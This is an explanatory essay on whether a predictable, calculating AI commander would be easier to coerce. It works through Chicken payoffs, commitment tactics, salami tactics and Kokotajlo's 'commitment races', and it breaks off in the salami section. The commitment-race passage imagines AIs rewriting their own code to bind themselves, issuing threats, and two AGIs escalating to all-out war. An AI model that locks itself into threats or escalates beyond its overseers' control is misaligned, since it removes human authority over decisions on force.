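# Whether a predictable, calculating AI decision-maker is easier to coerce

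## The argument that a predictable calculator can be coerced

Coercion is the use of threats to change what another party does. How easily a government gives way to threats depends partly on what its rivals expect it to do under pressure. If an AI system decided on the use of force, it might weigh costs and benefits without emotion, in ways that a rival can foresee. Would that make it easier to coerce than a human leader?

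In *AI Arms and Influence*, a short 2019 essay, Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, approached the question through a Jaguar Land Rover concept for a self-driving car. The car has cartoon-like eyes above its front bumper that flick towards a pedestrian who is about to step out. It detects pedestrians with separate sensors. Payne reasoned that without the eyes, pedestrians could be nearly certain that the car had detected them and would stop, so they would step out at will. Human drivers would drive recklessly, knowing that the machines would avoid them. The eyes restore some doubt, although the car will in fact always stop.

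The same worry arises in a military setting if an AI system commanding a border force replaces the car and a hostile neighbour replaces the pedestrian.

### The vocabulary of threats

Coercion works through the target's own decision. The coercing state leaves the choice to its target and tries to make one of the options painful. Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory* that a state using brute force simply seizes what it wants, so the other side's choices hardly matter.

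*Deterrence* is using a threat to persuade a party not to do something. In 1990 the United States sent troops to the Middle East to deter Iraq from moving into Saudi Arabia. *Compellence* is using a threat to persuade a party to do something, or to stop or undo something it has already begun. The air strikes on Iraq in January 1991 served largely to compel it to leave Kuwait. Compellence is harder because the target has to give way publicly. Biddle reports that a review of five studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes put the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent.

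*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry out its threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, on which much of the later theory rests, Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, though some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France. *Assurance* is the target's confidence that complying will spare it. Iraq had a reason to leave Kuwait only if its leaders believed that the bombing would then stop. In another chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling treated assurance as half of any working threat, since the pain has to appear to depend on what the target does.

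A *commitment* is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options, so that one will keep a threat or promise. Chiang Kai-shek made one by moving a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have left under fire, so an attacker had to expect them to fight. A *best response* is the action that does best for a player, given what the other player does. An advancing army's best response to a defender who will retreat over a bridge is to keep coming, but if the defender has burnt the bridge and must fight, and the ground is not worth a battle, the army's best response is to halt.

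### A game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the agent's listed first in each cell and the rival's second.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Swerving stands for backing down in a crisis, and the crash for a war that neither side wanted. The agent's best response is to swerve if the rival will go straight, since −1 is better than −10, and to go straight if the rival will swerve. Each driver therefore gains by convincing the other that he will not swerve.

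Even a weak belief that the agent will go straight can make a rival swerve. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the agent goes straight. A rival who goes straight expects (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*, and a rival who swerves expects −*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.1. Below that, going straight is the better choice, and above it, a rival who reasons this way swerves. Against an agent that is certain to swerve, *p* is zero and the rival gets its +1 without risk.

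### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that a machine would be easy to coerce needs four premises.

1. The agent is transparent: a rival can learn its goals, its decision rule or its next action in advance.
2. The agent is calculating: at each moment it picks the action with the best expected consequences from then on.
3. The agent is dispassionate: anger, pride and the wish for revenge add nothing to the value it puts on fighting.
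4. The rival can commit itself in plain view of the agent, or can divide what it wants into small pieces.

The rival can therefore take things from this agent that it would not dare to take from a human leader whose reaction is harder to predict.

The quickest way to coerce a calculating agent is through commitment. If one driver in a game of chicken visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and a calculating agent swerves. A rival that cannot commit may still use salami tactics, which means taking a large prize in slices, each too small to be worth a fight. If a strip of border land is worth 1 to the agent and a war would mean a loss of 10, the agent gives up the strip. When the rival comes for the next strip, the agent compares 1 with 10 again, because the land it has already lost doesn't affect future consequences.

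The rival can also discount the risk of self-destructive retaliation, which makes people wary of provoking a human being. Schelling thought this risk had uses. He wrote that it does not always help to be "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself", and a country known for being occasionally unreasonable may find that others test its commitments less.

A calm human government that is known to want to avoid war has the same weakness. Schelling was thinking of such a government when he expected the Soviets to assume that Washington would reconsider and find a way to let them off. To be easier to coerce, then, software would need to have these properties more fully than human leaders do, or display them more openly. Whether it does is an empirical question.

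Payne did not conclude that a military AI would give way. The self-driving car protects the pedestrian whatever happens, whereas a weapon system serves its owner's ends, and if you step in front of it "it might just run you down". He imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine" that could escalate a confrontation by itself. If its owner switched it on and could not intervene afterwards, neither the owner nor the enemy would know how far it would go, and that uncertainty ought to make the enemy hesitate. If both sides had one, Payne could not tell when either machine would back down, since machines do not feel intimidation or fear as people do.

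A machine without emotion lacks the fury that might lead it to punish a bully, but it also lacks the fright that a bully relies on. The agent in the matrix swerves because of the payoffs, however, so a fearless machine that values a crash at −10 will still swerve. Payne's machine escapes coercion only if its goals are different or if nobody can see how it will decide.

### The opposing argument

The opposite view also begins with a rival who can foresee what the agent will do.

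1. A threat deters only if the target expects the other side to carry it out, and expects to be safe if it complies.
2. Some wars begin because one side misjudges what the other will fight for.
3. An agent whose responses a rival can foresee leaves less room for that misjudgment.
4. The response that the rival foresees, if it crosses a stated line, is resistance.

The rival therefore stays on its own side of the line, and both avoid the crash.

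The premise about misjudgment has considerable support. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear strategy, notes that deterrence can fail even between rational parties when they lack information about each other's resolve and have reasons to misrepresent it. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that better predictions of a rival's behaviour would help deterrence and that opacity complicates it. Crisis games described in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, partly support this. Gaps in knowledge about an adversary's algorithms made escalation more likely, but only after fighting had begun. Schelling, despite his interest in impetuous leaders, wanted the United States to arrange a persuasive sequence of responses so that its deterrent would not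 be wholly "a matter of guessing a president's temper".

Machines might also make hard threats easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) found this effect in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, when they asked British parliamentarians and members of the public about automated nuclear threats.

Assurance is the weak point. Lonergan warns that handing decisions to AI may make a threat more credible but ruin any assurance, if nobody can call the machine off or if the adversary is unsure whether anybody can. An adversary that expects punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to comply.

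The two arguments disagree more about how the agent will respond to pressure than about whether a rival can predict that response. Predictability encourages a rival to push when the agent is expected to yield, but it doesn't always make the agent easier to coerce, because a rival who expects resistance has a reason to stop.

### Three senses of "predictable"

A rival may know an agent's goals without knowing what the agent will do. For instance, it may know that an AI commander values an island at 1 and counts a war as a loss of 10. But whether the commander will fight for the island also depends on what the commander believes about the rival and how it makes decisions.

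Knowing the agent's policy gives a rival a much bigger advantage. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as "fire on any warship that comes within twelve miles, and on no other". A rival who knows the rule can work out the result of every available move before making one.

A rival may know only what the decision-maker will do next. If a patrol boat has turned back at the same buoy every evening for a month, it will probably turn back there tonight, but a rival can't tell from this what the boat would do if it met a hostile ship.

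A rival can know an agent's policy without knowing its next action. For example, an agent might go straight with probability 0.2 and swerve otherwise. A rival who has read this policy can't tell what the agent will do this time, but it can calculate that its average payoff is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 if it goes straight and −0.2 if it swerves, so it swerves. The agent has disclosed its whole policy without conceding anything, although a rival who had already thrown away the wheel would crash with it one time in five.

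Arguments about transparent machines often conflate these senses. A developer may publish the goals it set for a system while the system remains what Payne calls a "black box". Lonergan points out that even engineers struggle to trace how a model reached an output, that firms keep models and training data proprietary, and that supposedly open models do not disclose everything. A rival who knows a machine's goals may still know little about its policy.

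### Recalculating, or keeping to a policy

Two agents can both have the payoffs in the matrix and still fare quite differently. One recalculates at every move. When its rival throws out the steering wheel, this agent compares −1 with −10 and swerves, and it will do the same in the next crisis. Before any crisis arose, the other agent adopted a policy of going straight whatever the rival does, and it keeps to that policy. A rival who learns of the policy in time then has to choose between −1 and −10, and swerves.

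The agent that keeps to its policy need not be angry or mad. It calculated earlier, comparing whole policies, while the other agent compares single actions. But it cannot save itself later by abandoning the policy. If the rival commits before it learns of the policy, or has an equally rigid policy of its own, both sides get −10.

Governments find it hard to convince anyone that they will not recalculate. On 22 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis became public, President Kennedy declared it American policy to treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack that required full retaliation. Full retaliation for one missile would probably have contradicted the strategy of controlled and flexible response that his defence secretary had set out less than six months before. Schelling still judged the threat "not entirely incredible",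 because merely affirming the policy made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. He also said that a government would retaliate in this way more readily on impulse than after reflection.

Software might hold to such a rule more firmly than a president can. Whether the agent recalculates at every step is therefore a design choice, but much of the argument for easy coercion assumes that it does.

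### Where AI stands in decisions on force

Both arguments concern an AI that itself chooses between yielding and fighting, but in late 2026 armed forces mostly use AI for decision support, in which software sorts information and proposes options for people to act on. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the American Maven system, which picks out possible targets in surveillance data, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026), American and Israeli forces used AI to track and sort targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 10,000 of them in four weeks.

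Nuclear uses of AI lag behind other military uses. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon gives them lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems still rely on human operators to interpret sensor data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having stated that they will not bring AI into key decisions on nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, 75 states called on every nuclear power to keep its weapons under human control, but Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting.

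Singer does not expect any leader, elected or authoritarian, to hand the launch decision to a machine. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their options over escalation. If that is right, leaders are less likely to give command to an AI that can be coerced, and equally less likely to give it to one that resists coercion, because a machine that keeps to a fixed policy also limits their options.

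However, the question still arises when a human must sign the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what human control means when officials depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to work without them. A rival who could foresee those assessments would have some of the same leverage over the officials who follow them. Claims about a machine that decides alone are still about the future, and Horowitz finds too little evidence to judge empirically even AI's present effect on nuclear stability. Researchers can currently test two narrower questions: how people treat a cautious machine and what AI models do in simulated crises.

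## Committing first in a game of Chicken

In Chicken, each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so the game has two stable outcomes. Either the agent swerves and the rival goes straight, or the rival swerves and the agent goes straight. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by changing course alone. The payoffs don't determine which driver will swerve.

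In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. A driver will do this only if both moves have the same expected payoff, which the earlier calculation showed happens when the other driver goes straight with probability 0.1. So each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time. Both swerve in 81 per cent of encounters, only one swerves in 18 per cent, and they crash in 1 per cent. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if they agreed to swerve.

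A worse crash makes this equilibrium safer. If a driver gains *w* by winning, loses *l* by giving way and loses *c* in a crash, each driver goes straight with probability *w* / (*w* + *c* − *l*). When *w* and *l* are both 1, raising *c* from 10 to 1,000 cuts that probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The drivers then crash once in a million encounters, and each has an average payoff of −0.001.

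### When the rival commits

Now suppose the rival moves first and openly does something that seems to make swerving impossible. The agent assigns probability *b* to the commitment being real, and expects a bluffer to swerve at the last moment. The break-even point is the same as before, so a calculating agent yields once *b* passes 10 per cent.

The agent yields even though it thinks the rival is very probably bluffing. If it can't tell bluffers from committed drivers, it yields to all of them as long as there are fewer than nine bluffers for every committed driver. If a bluffer goes straight anyway one time in twenty, the agent yields once *b* exceeds about 5.3 per cent. If bluffers always swerve but the loss from a crash is 1,000, *b* needs to exceed only 0.1 per cent. The prospect of a very large disaster made two uncommitted drivers careful, but it also lets a committed driver win when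 there is very little evidence that it has committed.

Committing is also risky for the rival, because the agent may fail to yield. If the probability of that is *e*, the rival's expected payoff is 1 − 11*e* from committing and −0.1 from leaving things to chance, so committing is better only when *e* is below 10 per cent. For a calculating agent whose decision rule the rival knows, *e* is close to zero. For a human leader who might be too angry, too slow or too confused to swerve, it could be above 10 per cent.

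### The discarded steering wheel

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the best-known example of such a commitment in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. His skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is going fast. Kahn added that this player has a problem if the other driver isn't watching or tries the same thing. He called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". The term means gaining a rational advantage from irrational conduct or from the expectation of it, according to a collection of his remarks from the Hudson Institute, the research centre he founded.

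People often credit the steering-wheel example to Schelling as well, since he worked out the reasoning behind it. He borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which holds responsible the party that could still have prevented a collision. He observed that in strategy, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to the other. He retold a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, Khrushchev agreed, but told the Western side that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

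Throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen and the wheel cannot be recovered. Schelling blamed most failures of deterrence on an option that the American government had failed to give up. Western troops in West Berlin had no graceful way to retreat, and the Soviets did not dare to attack them. The Western commitment to the whole city was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments could decide that they had no obligation to knock it down. Some states have tried to remove such options in advance. In April 1940, every Swiss soldier received an order stating that Switzerland would fight an attacker and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda. A system that launches weapons automatically would apply the same idea mechanically.

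A driver who throws out the steering wheel must also do it before the other driver does. In 1958 the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops in Lebanon before any Soviet move was under way. Schelling thought that, whatever those troops could have done in battle, their presence left the next dangerous step to the Soviets. Had Soviet forces already been there, the same landing might have started the clash. A commitment also has to leave the other side room to yield. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine, but when he attacked a hill he left its defenders a way to escape.

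### Bullies in repeated games

A rival that meets the same agent repeatedly may not need a dramatic gesture. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, showed this with simple programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Such a program learns the best response to any opponent that never changes its strategy.

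They set a strategy called Bully against it. Bully works out the opponent's best response to each of its own possible actions, then plays the action that gives it the highest payoff after that response. In the matrix used so far, swerving would lead the opponent to go straight, giving Bully −1, while going straight would lead the opponent to swerve, giving Bully +1. Bully therefore goes straight in every round and waits for the opponent to swerve.

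Littman and Stone's own version of Chicken had a milder crash. Both players got 3 if both swerved and 1 if both went straight, and a player who went straight alone got 3.5 while the other got 1.5. Littman and Stone ran each pairing for 30,000 rounds, repeated this 100 times and averaged the last 5,000 rounds. Bully earned about 3.37 against the learners. It fell short of 3.5 because the learners explored by choosing at random a tenth of the time, so they went straight in about one round in twenty (0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375). By the same arithmetic, the learners facing it earned about 1.48. When learners played each other, they averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. In most of these pairings, chance decided which learner ended up giving way.

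The learners lost even though they gave future rounds considerable weight, because they treated Bully's behavior as fixed and did not account for how their own resistance might change it. That assumption was correct for Bully, which never changes, but it would also make them yield to a rival that was only pretending to be stubborn.

Littman and Stone noticed that Chicken rewards a player for acting stupid. Two clever players would each try to convince the other that they won't back down, and each would put off learning for as long as possible. Two copies of the Bully strategy would crash in every round, and each would get a payoff of 1.

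A rival can also use subtler rules that respond to the agent's actions and tie the agent's payoff to the rival's own. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) shows when a player can enforce such rules, including extortionate ones, in Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game. Each kind of rule requires a minimum discount factor, the weight players give to the next round relative to the present one. So a rival may be unable to extort much in this way from an agent it will probably not meet again.

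### The commitment race

If committing first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described what might follow among "consequentialists", by which he meant agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether past malice produced their options. These agents are very similar to the calculating agent described earlier. Kokotajlo called them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they think will give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation to resist.

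In Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, and not strictly on clock time. An agent that studies its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and then its best response is to yield. If it commits before finding out, the rival may be the one that discovers a commitment and has to yield. Thinking longer can therefore be a disadvantage, much as learning early was for Littman and Stone's players.

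Adding a stage to the game gives a rough idea of the harm. Before driving, both sides simultaneously decide whether to throw out the wheel, then see each other's choice. If only one driver has thrown out the wheel, the other swerves. If both have, they crash. If neither has, they play the original game for an average of −0.1 each. Suppose each side throws out its wheel with probability *k*. Throwing it out is then worth 1 − 11*k* on average, and keeping it is worth −*k* − 0.1(1 − *k*). These are equal when *k* is about 0.109.

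The total risk of a crash then rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and each side's average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. Adding an even earlier chance to commit raises the risk to about 2.9 per cent. Both drivers would be better off if neither could remove their steering wheel, but a driver known never to remove theirs would lose every time.

These risks are small in a single crisis, but they accumulate over many. Kahn, quoted in a 1965 review in The New York Review of Books, worried about Chicken "being played once too often". Over fifty crises, a 1 per cent risk each time gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one crash, and a 2 per cent risk gives about 63 per cent.

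Agents that commit in order to protect themselves can also come into conflict. Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences (AIs able to do the full range of human intellectual work) that each resolve to punish bullying heavily but define it differently. One counts as bullying any demand for more than its opponent's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most that each could hope for. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

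The two standards can lead to very different settlements. Suppose A and B can each gain at most 10. B can have its full 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, for a product of 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If B has committed to the Nash solution and A to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each sees the other's honest demand as an attempt to take more than its fair share.

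People spend little time threatening one another, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives reasons why AIs might do it more. It says that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, that other agents could find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. An AI might also see little need for a reputation if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents who would exploit weakness. Kokotajlo called these strong claims that he held weakly, and he was not certain the problem was big. The argument is theoretical, and the arithmetic above depends on payoffs chosen for illustration.

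### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that commitment races happen only between agents that will, in some sense, "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If someone demands $6 and claims to be unable to accept less, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player would have done better to ask for $5, no matter how early they committed to demanding $6.

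The same method works in Chicken. Suppose two drivers would otherwise both swerve and get 0 each. A rival who throws out the steering wheel expects 1 − 11*x* if the agent goes straight with probability *x*. Once *x* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the rival expects less than 0 and does better to keep the wheel. The agent doesn't have to go straight every time, but the rival has to know its policy. A transparent agent therefore has an advantage, because a rival who wrongly thinks it always yields will throw out the wheel anyway.

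Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He expected that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was less confident about the agents people will actually build. An expert asked to define rationality today would probably give a textbook theory in which each player should choose the best response to the other's move. Engineers might build that theory into a system, or the system might absorb it from its surroundings while still immature. The theory might also work well in tasks with no opponent, so that a machine keeps relying on it until the machine is already in a race to commit first.

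Wei Dai, who devised an influential theory of how agents should choose policies in advance, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky's agent avoids surrender because it compares whole policies. But a government that buys a military system gets whatever decision rule its developers managed to produce, and Kokotajlo worries about that rule.

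### Refusing to look

An agent might protect itself by refusing to observe a rival's commitments. If a driver wears a blindfold, a rival who knows it gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran in the early 1950s, may have had similar protection. Schelling wrote that Western threats did not get through to him very well and that diplomats were unsure whether he understood them. A rival will probably not bother to threaten someone who can't hear the threat. The rival may turn to force instead, and in 1953 Britain and the United States backed the coup that removed Mossadegh.

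A decision-maker that ignores threats also misses useful warnings. In 1950 China tried to tell the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. According to Schelling, the Americans either did not receive the message, did not understand it or did not believe it, and they advanced with their forces badly exposed.

If both drivers wear blindfolds and both know it, they are back in the original game, with its 1 per cent risk of a crash. The risk is much worse if each puts on a blindfold without learning that the other has too. Each may then go straight, expecting a sighted rival to notice the blindfold and give way. A blindfold is itself a commitment, so drivers can race to put one on.

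### Refusing to yield

Another defence is a policy of never yielding to threats that someone makes only to exploit the agent. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this in 1984 with a story about two people on a desert island. One always carries out threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island, which he uses to force the other to work. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats, because threatening such a person can lead only to an explosion that kills both. The plan works until the bomb's owner forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it by refusing.

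The policy's success depends on how many rivals are stubborn, meaning they commit regardless of the agent's policy. The other rivals know the agent's policy and best-respond to it. The table gives the agent's payoffs in the Chicken matrix, again assuming both drivers swerve if nobody commits.

| Agent's response to a discarded wheel | Payoff against a rival who best-responds | Payoff against a stubborn rival | Better than yielding if stubborn rivals are fewer than |
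|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | – |
| Go straight slightly more than 1 time in 11 | 0 | about −1.82 | 55% |
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | 10% |

A player who goes straight occasionally loses much less than one who goes straight every time, and deters the same rivals. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* takes a similar approach to repeated games, computing behaviour that punishes the other player enough while reducing the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. It applies the method to self-driving cars, which Payne imagined pedestrians taking advantage of. The method assumes that the other player will best-respond, so, like the policies in the table, it fails against a stubborn one.

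When both sides refuse to yield, the outcome depends on whether they agree about what is fair. Suppose two players are splitting $10 and each thinks it deserves $6. One demands $6. The other thinks that player's fair share is $4, so it follows Yudkowsky's method and accepts with a probability just under 4/6. About a third of their deals collapse, although neither player meant to exploit the other. All of them would collapse if the second player always refused the demand.

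A rival could also commit to punishing any agent whose idea of fairness differs from its own. The agent's designers would then have a reason to give it the rival's idea of fairness beforehand, so the threat would work on the designers instead of the agent. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward this either, but that depends on them agreeing about what counts as bullying, and agents that began with different beliefs may not agree.

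### Conditional commitments

An agent can also make its threat conditional, promising to swerve if the rival does and to go straight only if the rival has thrown out its steering wheel. Littman and Stone tested a repeated version of this strategy, which they called Godfather. In Chicken, it swerves in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It earned between 2.85 and 2.95 against the learners, less than Bully did, but its opponents did far better than Bully's.

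Two Godfathers would get 3 each as long as neither made a mistake. After one mistake, they would punish each other in alternate rounds, taking turns getting 3.5 and 1.5, for an average of 2.5. A second mistake at the wrong moment would leave both going straight, for 1 each, until another mistake ended the pattern.

In a single crisis there may be no later round in which to recover. If each side promises to swerve only after the other has proved that it will, neither can go first, unless perhaps they can read each other's code. If their promises specify different settlements, the two sides are in the same position as Kokotajlo's warring AIs. An agent could make its promise more flexible, for example by agreeing to drop its own standard if the other side offers a convincing reason. But that leaves a loophole like the one Schelling saw in the Western commitment to Berlin, and a rival will expect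 the agent to use it.

### Delays before commitments bind

A delay could prevent the accident in which both drivers throw out their steering wheels, neither knowing that the other is doing the same. If a commitment took effect only after a day, and its maker could cancel it until then, two sides that committed at the same time would learn of the clash and could both withdraw.

If both have the same delay, though, committing has almost no downside, so both will do it. As the deadline approaches, each would rather the other cancelled, so they are playing Chicken again, with cancelling in place of swerving. If both cancel, they still have the original game to play. The payoffs are the same as with instant commitments, so the equilibrium in which each chooses at random carries the same total risk of a crash, about 2 per cent. Both would still be better off if neither could commit.

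Kokotajlo suggested a related kind of delay, in which an AI would avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had worked out a good bargaining policy. This helps only if its rivals are equally patient or its policy can withstand commitments they have already made. Outsiders would struggle to check either kind of delay, and each side gains by secretly shortening its own. An agent that waits a day loses to a rival that waits an hour, because the rival has already committed while the agent can still back down.

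## Salami tactics against a known threshold

A rival that can't irrevocably commit itself to a course can still advance in small steps. Schelling was sure that a child invented the method. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, because he isn't yet "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

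The term "salami tactics" comes from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of making his opponents abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) treats each slice as a small fait accompli, a change one side makes without the other's consent, which the other must then accept or try to undo.

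Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, imagined an armed robber who wants a rich man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, demand it and threaten to shoot, or snatch it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. Snatching it is a fait accompli. The robber doesn't need a credible threat to get the wallet this way, though one would help him keep it, and the victim has to decide whether to start a fight.

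### How often states take instead of threatening

States seize territory much more often than they extract it by threats. Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, against 13 cases in which a state gave up land under threat. Islands are a common target. Altman found 36 island seizures since 1918, and only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to a war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36.

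These counts are weak evidence about more valuable territory. Most of the cases since 1945 involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy. The counts also leave out land that nobody tried to take because the owner's threats worked. Small seizures can also backfire. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book on 175 attempts at conquest, reports that misjudged faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

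The defenders in all these cases were human governments. People already give way to small seizures, so a machine would be easier to coerce only if it gave way more often or more predictably.

### When the victim accepts the loss

Maass reduced the victim's decision to one comparison. Let *i* be what the victim has just lost, *x* what it expects to lose later if it accepts this loss, *v* the probability that retaliation would reverse the seizure, and *r* what it would lose by retaliating. The victim accepts the loss when *r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

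An attacker can influence every term, as the United States did when it took Florida from Spain. Spain's American empire was breaking up in the 1810s, so *r* was high because a war would have been ruinous. President James Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts, then annexed the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort but one, and Spain had little hope of getting them back, so *v* was low. To keep *x* low, the American government blamed private adventurers and a general who had exceeded his orders, and it offered Spain a firm border further west. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. The Americans who agreed to the border knew that their country would probably violate it eventually.

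A seizure is most attractive to an attacker when it is easy and opens the way to further seizures. Maass finds the same conditions in Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. But he chose both cases because they fit the model, so they illustrate it more than they test it.

### Ten slices

Suppose a defender holds ten slices of land, each worth 10 to it, and an attacker can try to take one at a time. The defender can give up the slice or fight for it. The defender loses 35 by fighting but keeps that slice and all the others it still holds. The attacker would rather stop than fight, and both sides know all of this.

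A defender that considers each slice separately will give up 10 rather than lose 35 in a fight. After doing this ten times, it has lost 100, although it would have lost only 35 by fighting over the first slice.

This defender is calculating badly because it ignores the slices the attacker will take next. To account for them, a calculating agent has to work backward from the last slice. With one slice left, the agent loses 10 by yielding and 35 by fighting, so it yields. With two left, it yields again, because losing 10 now and 10 later is still better than losing 35. With four left, yielding would mean losing 10 now and 30 later, so the agent would fight. The attacker foresees this and doesn't try to take that slice.

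| Slices left | Cost of yielding (now + later) | Defender would | Attacker | Defender's loss from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | yield | takes it | 10 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | yield | takes one | 20 |
| 3 | 10 + 20 = 30 | yield | takes one | 30 |
| 4 | 10 + 30 = 40 | fight | stops | 0 |
| 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 | yield | takes one | 10 |
| 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 | yield | takes one | 20 |
| 7 | 10 + 20 = 30 | yield | takes one | 30 |
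| 8 | 10 + 30 = 40 | fight | stops | 0 |
| 9 | 10 + 0 = 10 | yield | takes one | 10 |
| 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | yield | takes one | 20 |

With five slices left, the agent yields again because it knows the attacker will stop at four. The pattern repeats, and the agent would fight when eight slices are left. Starting from ten, the attacker therefore takes two slices and stops, and the agent loses 20.

Cutting thinner slices doesn't help the attacker much here. If the attacker cut the same land into a hundred slices worth 1 each, it would get about 30 of them before it had to stop. An agent that reasons backward never gives up more than it would lose in one fight, because it would fight instead.

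But the result depends on both sides making the same calculation. If the defender would lose 55 by fighting, it would fight only with six slices left, and the attacker could safely take four. An attacker that believes the loss is 55 when it is really 35 will try to take a third slice and start a war. The defender also has to be sure that the attacker will go on. With eight slices left, the defender loses 10 by yielding, and another 30 later if the attacker continues. If it sees one chance in five that the attacker will stop after this slice, its expected loss from yielding is 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, which is less than 35, so it yields. This is why promises about a final border are worth making, even to a suspicious defender.

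A defender that has visibly bound itself to fight for the first slice loses nothing, because the attacker never starts. An obstinate attacker might attack anyway, and the defender would then lose 35 in the fight. Against the same attacker, the agent that reasons backward loses 55, because it gives up two slices and then has to fight. The bound defender does worse than that agent only if the attacker wanted a single slice badly enough to fight for it, or if something set off the defender's response by mistake when there was no attack.

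A military system could resemble any of these defenders. If its developers built it to assess each incident separately, it would behave like the one that loses everything, even if every assessment were accurate.

### When the attacker doesn't know the threshold

Suppose instead that the defender follows a simpler rule and fights over any single loss above some threshold. If the attacker knows the threshold is 20, it takes slices of 19 until little is left. CEPA, a research centre on European policy, warns that a slice cut too thickly prompts escalation. An attacker that doesn't know the threshold therefore has to be more careful.

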